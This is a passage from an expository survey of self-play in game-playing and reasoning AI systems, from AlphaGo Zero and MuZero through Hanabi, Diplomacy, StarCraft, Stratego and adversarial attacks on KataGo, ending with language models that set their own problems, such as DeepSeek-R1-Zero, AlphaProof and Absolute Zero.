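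After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer some that nobody had known. It learned the ladder surprisingly late. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, and people learn it in their first lessons. A person can follow one by repeating a simple step, but the program had to learn what happens dozens of moves later.

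### The same network trained on human moves

For a more direct comparison, DeepMind trained a second network with the same design to predict human moves, using amateur games from the KGS Go server. It then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

The network trained on human games predicted the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network from the three-day run. But when each network guided a search in actual games, the self-play player was stronger within the first 24 hours of training and finished far ahead. So predicting good players' moves is a different skill from winning, and past some point, better prediction does not lead to more wins.

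Silver and colleagues reported conflicting results on a third measure, how well each network predicted the winners of professional games. They wrote that the human-trained network predicted better, but their table shows a lower error for the self-play network, 0.177 against 0.207. If the table is right, the self-play network predicted the winners of human games better than the network trained on human games.

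This experiment is good evidence that the training data set a ceiling on performance. Both networks had the same design, so the difference came from what they learned from and how. But the human-trained network only imitated amateur games and, unlike AlphaGo Master, never went on to self-play. Imitation alone therefore stops well short of what this design can do, though a player that begins with imitation might still catch up.

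A network trained without human games ranked the professional's move first, out of as many as 362 options, 49.0% of the time. The longer run raised this to 51.3%. Since self-play found these moves, much of what professionals do must come from the game itself and not from fashion or habit.

### Why the Elo ratings need care

A rating of 5,185 suggests play far beyond any human's, but it is weaker evidence than the match results. A program that plays mostly against its own earlier versions may learn to exploit their particular weaknesses, and its rating then rises more than it would against other opponents. Silver and colleagues warned that this bias would have made AlphaGo's ratings "unrealistically high", so they tied the scale to human play by including the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

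Those matches were short. Lee's score of one game in five implies that AlphaGo was about 240 points stronger than he was. One more win for him would have reduced the implied gap to 70 points. Later versions are rated through games against other programs, so any error in this first estimate carries over to them. AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 also can't be compared with a chess grandmaster's 2,700, because Go and chess ratings come from separate groups of players.

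The match results are better evidence of AlphaGo Zero's strength. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its games against top professionals, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master. It would be very surprising if a professional could beat AlphaGo Zero by playing well in the ordinary way. An odd strategy might still work, since people later found some that defeated strong Go programs.

### AlphaZero and the argument about its chess match

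AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. It allowed for draws, updated one network continuously instead of testing each new version against the best so far, and used nearly the same settings for all three games. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the network.

The table gives the results of three 100-game matches, played at one minute per move. The last column converts each score into a difference in Elo rating.

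| Game | Training | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 100 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 400 |
| Go | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 | 70 |

Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs already stronger than any human, scored positions using features and rules that people had refined over many years. AlphaZero beat both while examining far fewer positions, in chess 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It could do this because its network focused the search on the most promising lines of play.

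During self-play, AlphaZero also found the 12 most popular human chess openings without having seen any of them. Grandmasters later studied its games for new ideas.

Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. It had a fixed minute per move, so it could not save time for difficult positions, and it played without its usual library of openings. The two programs also ran on such different hardware that nobody could say whether the contest was equal.

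Some of these complaints were fair. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match, reported in the final version of the paper in *Science* in 2018. Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of memory, and each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its lead was about 50 Elo points, half the earlier figure, so the first match probably overstated AlphaZero's advantage. The complaint about openings was the weakest, because the first version of the paper had already reported 100-game matches from each of 12 popular human openings, and AlphaZero came out ahead overall.

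None of the complaints affects the question of human data. Even if AlphaZero had only drawn with Stockfish, it would still have reached a superhuman level in chess within a day without seeing a human game.

In Go, AlphaZero's opponent was AlphaGo Zero after three days of training, not the much stronger version from the 40-day run. Silver and colleagues said they had not tried to repeat such a long run. The match therefore shows that the more general method works in Go, but not that AlphaZero was the best Go player.

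### MuZero and planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search relied on exact rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal replies, and detect the end of the game. Such rules are easy to provide for chess, but nobody can write equally exact rules for a busy street or a chemical plant.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules from the search. Their program, MuZero, has to learn for itself what its moves lead to. It does this with three functions, all parts of one network that trains together:

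- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the program has seen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- r, s′ = g(s, a) takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **p**, v = f(s) gives the policy and value for a hidden state.

The search is nearly the same as before, except that g replaces the rules. In training, the program takes a sequence of five moves from a past game, runs it through g, and adjusts the network so that the predicted rewards, values and policies at each step match what happened in the game and what the search recommended.

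The hidden state does not have to resemble a board, and the network can leave out anything that makes no difference to good play. In the game of stones from the first section, the hidden state after a player takes two stones from five need not contain the number three. It is enough that f gives this state a value of zero for the player who moves next, and that further imagined moves also lead to correct values.

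MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and in Go it did slightly better with a smaller network. Its learned model of Go was reliable even in searches much longer than those used in training, which took about a tenth of a second each. When both programs searched for ten seconds per move, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the exact rules.

MuZero also played 57 Atari video games, seeing only the screen. It outscored the best previous system on 42 of them. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score. Schrittwieser and colleagues called this superhuman, but the comparison was with a tester rather than a champion, so the scores do not establish that MuZero was better than the best human in every game. It also needed 20 billion frames of experience, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A second version, which reused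 old experience more efficiently, reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play.

Planning helped much less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate there than in Go. If they are right, planning may also help less in other less orderly settings, because looking further ahead is of little use when the predictions are poor.

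The claim that MuZero learned without the rules also needs some qualification. MuZero's search did not have the rules, but the program it practised in did. That program carried out each move, reported the winner, and supplied the legal moves in the current position. The designers also built in some knowledge. For chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last 8 so that it could predict draws correctly. To make that choice, they had to know that a chess game can be drawn after 50 moves by each side without progress.

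### Marcus's objection and the reply

Marcus had argued that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate because its search, rules and board were built in. He also thought that the kind of built-in structure mattered, and that the program depended more on specific built-in knowledge than a person does. People are not born with tree search or the rules of Go, yet they can learn a new game in minutes, play it on a board of another size, or try to lose on purpose. AlphaGo Zero could do none of these without new training or help from its programmers.

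He then objected to drawing general lessons from it. If a program still plays well after researchers remove all but a few of its built-in parts, they have shown that those parts are enough for two-player, turn-based games with no chance or hidden information, but not that they would be enough for language or for understanding other people. He expected that even a single system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than a program for either one alone.

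AlphaZero and MuZero showed that much of the game-specific knowledge built into such systems was unnecessary. AlphaZero did not use the board's symmetries, even in Go, and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, a result *Learning to Play* also notes. When Silver and colleagues removed the board layout from the network's representation of moves in chess and shogi, training was only slightly slower. MuZero then stopped using the rules in its search, and the same method worked for both board games and Atari, with some changes to the inputs and settings.

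This suggests that some built-in knowledge reduces the experience a program needs without raising the level it can finally reach. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in training, while the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days played 4.9 million and could learn from each position in eight orientations. A program can learn what its designers might have built in when a simulator produces millions of games overnight, but it might not be able to in a field where every trial costs money or takes a week.

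Marcus's argument about search has stronger support. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero without search on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. All these programs also kept convolutional layers, and Marcus had said he would be astonished if DeepMind did without them. No experiment in these papers tests whether a network could have learned to search on its own.

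He was also right about the kind of game. Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their method does not directly address games such as poker, where players hold cards their opponents cannot see.

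## Where self-play needed human help, 2019–2025

Chess, shogi and Go have two players and no hidden information, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Many other games hide information, as poker does, have more than two players, or require cooperation. When researchers applied self-play to these games, programs could handle hidden information but had much more trouble working with partners they had not trained with. In some very long games, they also needed help to get started.

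### Why two-player zero-sum games suit self-play

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose that two separate training runs find two different equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and that the first player from one run then meets the second player from the other. If u is the first player's average payoff,

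u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

Each step holds because one of the players is making the best reply. For example, y is the second player's best reply to x, so switching to y′ cannot hurt the first player. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the payoffs are equal, and the two strangers do exactly as well as if they had trained together.

It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium a program finds. In a fair game, an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, including a human whose habits the program has never seen.

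Finding an equilibrium is harder than showing that one exists. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program trains only against its latest copy and that copy always plays rock, it will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. One solution is to train against a mixture of all past versions, which pushes the program toward playing each option a third of the time, a strategy no opponent can exploit.

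### Games with more than one convention

Cooperation removes the guarantee. Suppose that two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver can keep left or keep right. Both drivers receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Program keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Program keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

A program that keeps left with probability p scores p² + (1 − p)² with a copy of itself. This score is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5, and a small drift in either direction raises it. Training therefore ends with a program that always keeps left or always keeps right, and either earns a perfect score in self-play.

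The program settles on one side by chance. Half the time, a second training run will settle on the other side, and the two programs will score 0 together. A game with ten independent two-way choices has 1,024 possible conventions, so two runs would agree on all ten about one time in a thousand.

More intelligence would not help a program deduce which side of the road people drive on in a given country. Either side was possible, so the program has to observe the convention or be told.

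### Hanabi with unfamiliar partners

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They share a limited supply of hints and try to play cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A hint can carry extra meaning if both players understand it the same way.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 programs with each of several methods. They varied the network design and the random starting point, then paired the programs with one another.

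| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The programs in the first row were nearly perfect with their own partners and almost useless with others. One used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

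Other-Play discourages private codes by training each program with a partner for whom the colours have been shuffled. A code that depends on blue fails if the partner sees blue as red. Hu and colleagues illustrated the idea with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two programs trained separately would match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. A program trained by Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a separately trained partner can also single out.

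Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. The sample was small and none of the players were experts, but the Other-Play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

Later methods made separately trained programs even more consistent. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) interprets a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference player had made them, so that no secret code can develop. In the paper, the method's simplest version scored 20.5 in three-player Hanabi with its own copies and 20.4 with separately trained ones.

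But programs that play well with each other can still play poorly with people. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested a form of self-play that keeps the program's choices more random during training. Separately trained copies scored 24.43 with each other, but 11.64 with bots trained on human games and 4.41 with a bot that follows a written set of human conventions.

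Chirra and colleagues then asked language models to write Hanabi-playing programs. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received only the rules and the goal of working well with strangers, its programs scored 14.87 with the convention-following bot. After the model read a description of the conventions, the score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. The best results came from a neural network that trained by self-play with a reward for matching the moves of a program written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 21.97 with the convention-following bot and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games.

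Both language models had learned from human text, so even the programs written from the rules alone relied on human data. Four such models could recall most of the Hanabi conventions when Chirra and colleagues quizzed them. This knowledge probably explains part of the models' advantage over programs trained from scratch.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe before the First World War. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, but they still need allies, since an attack often succeeds only if another player's army supports it, and the support order must name the exact move being supported.

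In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn, so earlier programs learned from human games which actions were worth considering. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that finds these actions by itself. It starts from a few promising actions, changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at random, and keeps a change if it does well against the opponents' current strategies.

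DORA first learned a two-player version, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after correcting for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA on the full game and tested it against programs that had learned from people. One was DipNet, trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, *No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Another was SearchBot, a stronger program that adds search to a network trained on human games. Each score below is for one program against six copies of another, and equally good players would score 14.3%.

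| Single player | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| DORA, second training run | – | – | 3.2% |
| Program that began with human games, then used self-play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average against SearchBots, but a single SearchBot did far worse against copies of DORA. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that DORA plays well within conventions that differ from human ones. The second training run supports this, because its agent was trained by the same method but scored only 3.2% against copies of the first run's agent.

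These results don't completely separate skill from convention, because six identical programs coordinate perfectly with each other, which would put any outsider at a disadvantage. But the last row shows that self-play itself was not the problem, since a program that started from human games and then improved by self-play easily beat the SearchBots.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a program that searches for strong moves but is penalized for straying from a model of human play. According to the paper, this method predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better.

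### StarCraft and the problem of getting started

Human data can also help in zero-sum games, for a different reason. In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time on a map they can only partly see. DeepMind's AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. AlphaStar then improved by playing in a league of programs. Some members, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main players. This made it harder for the main players to cycle through strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

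Human games continued to influence this second stage. AlphaStar paid a penalty if its choices drifted too far from those of the imitation network, and it often received extra reward for following a build order (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect by adding these uses of human data one at a time:

| Use of human games | Elo |
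|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that does nothing is rated 0, and the easiest bot supplied with the game is rated 418. AlphaStar trained without human games was rated below that easiest bot. Starting its training from imitation of human play added little beyond imitation alone, and most of the later improvement came from keeping the program close to human play while it trained.

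Good StarCraft strategies are hard to find by trial and error. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it has not yet learned to use them. Reinforcement learning then steers it away from aircraft. Human games show that the strategy is worth pursuing.

These experiments were much smaller than the full training run and used one map and one pairing of the game's three races. They show that this method needed human data at this scale, not that every method would.

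The full version of AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. Roughly 180 players ranked above it, so it was not superhuman in the sense used here.

Self-play did succeed without human data in Generals.io, a smaller game in which two players expand across a grid in real time and cannot see most of each other's territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained with ordinary self-play and rewarded only for winning. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Generals.io is far simpler than StarCraft, but the result shows that real-time play and a partly hidden map do not by themselves make human data necessary.

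### OpenAI Five and the hand-made reward

OpenAI took a different approach with OpenAI Five, which trained by self-play and did not imitate human games. The program played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reported that the program beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none.

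A game of Dota 2 takes the program about 20,000 steps, so it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which steps mattered. The designers therefore used their knowledge of the game to add rewards for events such as collecting resources and penalties for others such as losing a hero. They found these additions important for successful training. They also wrote fixed rules for buying items and limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

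Some of this served the same purpose as AlphaStar's replays, though none of it is human data as defined here. A person who knows that gold is useful can write that into the reward, so the program doesn't have to learn it from thousands of lost games.

Dota 2 also requires teamwork, but this did not cause the trouble seen in Hanabi. Copies of the same network controlled all five heroes, so they had all learned the same conventions.

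After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, and without them it won about 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in 42 games altogether.

### Stratego and hidden information

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an enemy piece's identity only when it fights one of their own. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. The best move depends on what the opponent believes, and a player who never bluffs becomes easy to predict.

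DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by self-play in 2022. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it reached third place among players on the Gravon website, so the best humans were still ahead.

Three years later, a program called Ataraxos passed them. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained it from scratch for a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial research on the game had cost millions. It has three parts:

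1. One pair of networks learns by self-play to arrange the pieces and to move them. Training makes large changes at first and smaller ones later, and it also pulls the strategy toward more varied play, strongly at first and then more weakly. This damps the cycles that hidden information tends to cause.
2. Another network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. It can train on self-play games because the true answer is known there.
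3. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of the enemy's pieces, plays out its options against each one, and adjusts its strategy for that move.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to study the program for weaknesses. He also knew that it would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for every win. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

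The same techniques set new records in Hanabi when the program played with copies of itself. This confirms that hidden information alone is no longer a serious obstacle, but it doesn't address the problem of playing with unfamiliar partners.

### How people beat superhuman Go programs

If self-play approaches an unbeatable strategy in zero-sum games, the best Go programs should be safe from tricks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does.

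The attacker began with random parameters and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since it was meant to exploit KataGo, not copy it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to stronger versions as it began to win.

The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues closed that loophole and trained another attacker, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. They estimated that KataGo plays far above the best human level at that setting. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

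Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo by building a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, then slowly surrounding the ring of KataGo's stones from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how KataGo misses many chances to save its stones. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

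People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong player, Kellin Pelrine, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

The weakness isn't limited to KataGo. The ring attack also works against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

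This does not contradict the mathematics of zero-sum games, because KataGo has not reached an equilibrium. If both sides in self-play misjudge rings in the same way, neither will try to exploit the mistake, so it can persist through millions of games.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against an improved version of KataGo.

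Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others:

- **More training on ring positions.** A new ring attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A different attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, won 91% against the December 2023 version with a smaller search.
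- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** Researchers trained an attacker, then trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated the process. The final KataGo beat the earlier attackers reliably. A fresh attacker then won 81% of games against it after using less than 5% as much computing as the defender.
- **A different kind of network.** Go programs generally use convolutional networks, so Tseng and colleagues built a professional-level program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Ring attacks beat it as well.

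The last result makes self-play a likelier cause than the network design. A reader commenting on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the first attack, had asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs or many. The repairs suggest it had many, although attacks did become harder when KataGo searched more. KataGo did not learn a general defence from many thousands of examples, whereas beginners can learn to avoid the ring trick after a short explanation.

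### What "superhuman" means after these attacks

The title of that forum post is right if "superhuman" means that no human can beat the program with any legal strategy. It goes too far if the word refers to ordinary play, because KataGo would beat any professional who tried to win by playing good Go. A claim of superhuman play should therefore state whether it refers to average results against normal opponents or to the worst case, against someone who has searched for a weakness.

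Most of the results above come from games against opponents that weren't trained to exploit the program. DORA beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, but a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of their games. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a flaw in Ataraxos. That is a better test than a single match, but a much weaker one than training a program to exploit Ataraxos.

The Go attacks also complicate the idea that programs had left people behind. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the ring trick before a program found it. But once people had seen it, they understood it well enough to use it against other programs and in new positions.

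### Success outside board games

Marcus had complained that AlphaGo Zero could not pick up a new game in minutes, as people can. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), partly answered this complaint. It trained in a simulated three-dimensional world where software could generate more than 10^40 tasks. In each task, objects combined according to rules, some of them hidden, so the agent had to experiment.

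DeepMind's agent got several tries at each task and remembered its earlier attempts. During training, the system favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. When DeepMind gave the trained agent new tasks designed by people, it adapted about as quickly as human players did, without any change to its network's parameters. All the tasks came from the same kind of world, however, so this is evidence of flexibility only within that kind of world.

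DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. MuZero's model predicts only what matters for choosing moves, while DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct what it sees. It handled more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data.

Getting a diamond in Minecraft requires a long chain of steps, such as cutting wood, making tools and smelting iron. In 2022 OpenAI trained a program to do it using about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. DreamerV3 used no such video, but its designers gave it a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way and made blocks break faster than usual. As in Dota 2, a hand-made reward partly replaced human examples. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds from scratch, but human players do so routinely,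 so the result was not superhuman.

People wrote the learning rules for all the systems above. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues automated that part of the design. Many agents learned to play different games using the same candidate rule, and the system adjusted the rule so that agents using it would earn more reward.

The resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on the standard set of Atari games, where 1 is the score of a human tester. It outperformed every rule designed by people, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). A second version, discovered with more varied games, was even stronger. The rule makes predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance, and Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page reports that some of them anticipate large rewards.

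People still chose the games, the scores and the form the rule could take. But the result weakens the argument that from-scratch systems owe their success to learning methods designed by humans.

### When systems can do without human data

Every system in this record that succeeded from scratch depended on a simulator, and the cheapest to train had fast ones. Straka and colleagues can run more than 40 million frames of Generals.io per second on one GPU. OpenAI Five ran its games at about half normal speed and compensated with thousands of processors and ten months of work. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

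The reward also has to be clear, and a beginner has to be able to earn it. StarCraft has a clear reward, but without human examples AlphaStar rarely found the strategies that would have earned it. In Dota 2 and Minecraft, designers solved the same problem by rewarding intermediate steps.

Finally, self-play can succeed without human help only if success doesn't depend on conventions that people happen to share. Self-play cannot reveal those conventions, though a system may not need many human examples to learn them. AlphaStar used nearly a million human games to find good strategies, but in Hanabi, a language model already trained on text needed only a written explanation of what the hints mean.

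## Language models that set their own problems, 2024–2026

A language model trained on text about Hanabi has already learned conventions that a self-play program could only learn from a partner. It learns them in its first stage of training, on a large body of mostly human-written text, which produces a base model. Later training can use a form of self-play in which the model both proposes problems and tries to solve them. The reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks answers without human judgement, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker. Where no verifier exists, some systems base the reward on a vote among the model's own answers.

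Researchers often say that such systems learn from "zero data", meaning that nobody supplied problems or answers for the later training. The base model was still trained on human text, so these systems did not learn from scratch, unlike a few recent models that start from random parameters.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The training method behind most of these systems first became widely known in a version that used problems written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

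For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model writes 16 answers. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. There is also a reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. Leaving that aside, a right answer earns r = 1 and a wrong one r = 0, and training then uses

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

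If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to write answers like the four right ones. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question several times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The 77.9% and 86.7% scores are both well above the average human competitor's score, but that is a much lower standard than the best competitor's score.

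The answers also grew longer during training, and the model increasingly rechecked its work, often after writing the word "wait". Nobody had rewarded length or rechecking. But the base model's training text presumably included many examples of people catching their own mistakes, so the later training may have made an existing pattern more common instead of creating a new one.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that a language model can learn to reason better without copying human reasoning. Its training still relied on human data, in the form of fixed questions with reference answers. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.

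### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to mathematical proofs. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. Its search starts with a goal to prove and tries a *tactic*, a command that carries out one proof step. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the goals that remain. Induction, for example, splits one goal into a base case and an inductive step, and the search has to prove both.

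A Go program can always play a copy of itself, which matches its strength, but a theorem prover has no opponent and needs a supply of problems at the right level. Google DeepMind trained a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, according to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Producing several translations of each problem gave 80 million formal statements, according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026). Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out, a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can learn even from a false one.

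Before any of this practice, AlphaProof's network trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 300,000 examples of proof steps. Google DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and to Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written mathematics, "without whom AlphaProof wouldn't have been possible".

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. The comparison with the contestants is inexact because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

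AlphaProof set problems for itself during the contest. When it could not solve a question, it generated variations of that question, trained on those it could prove, and returned to the original. This reinforcement learning on a single problem is the part of AlphaProof closest to self-play.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) suggests why the human proofs mattered. It describes a prover of this kind built with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing, which still solved 50.8% of a standard set of competition and undergraduate problems with 16 tries at each. Kripner and Straka kept a first stage of training on human-written text and proofs because producing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. AlphaStar had a similar problem in StarCraft.

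### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written problems too. A single language model writes problems about short programs and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks both the problems and the solutions.

Every exercise involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever is missing. For example, a program that adds up the squares of a list of numbers gives 14 for the input [1, 2, 3].

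- **Deduction:** the model sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, 14.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the output, and finds an input that works. [3, 2, 1] is also correct, because the interpreter only checks that the program returns 14.
- **Induction:** it sees some inputs and outputs along with a short description, and writes the program. The interpreter then tests it on pairs that the model has not seen.

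To create an exercise, the model writes a program and an input, and an interpreter runs the program to get the output. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs when run twice. It starts with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It also shows the model earlier exercises and asks for something different.

The model also earns a reward for proposing good exercises. If p is the share of attempts that solve an exercise, the reward is 1 − p, or 0 if every attempt fails. A later system, R-Zero, used 1 − 2|p − ½| instead, minus a penalty for repetition. The table gives both rewards, without the penalty, for an exercise that the model attempts eight times.

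| Attempts that succeed | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

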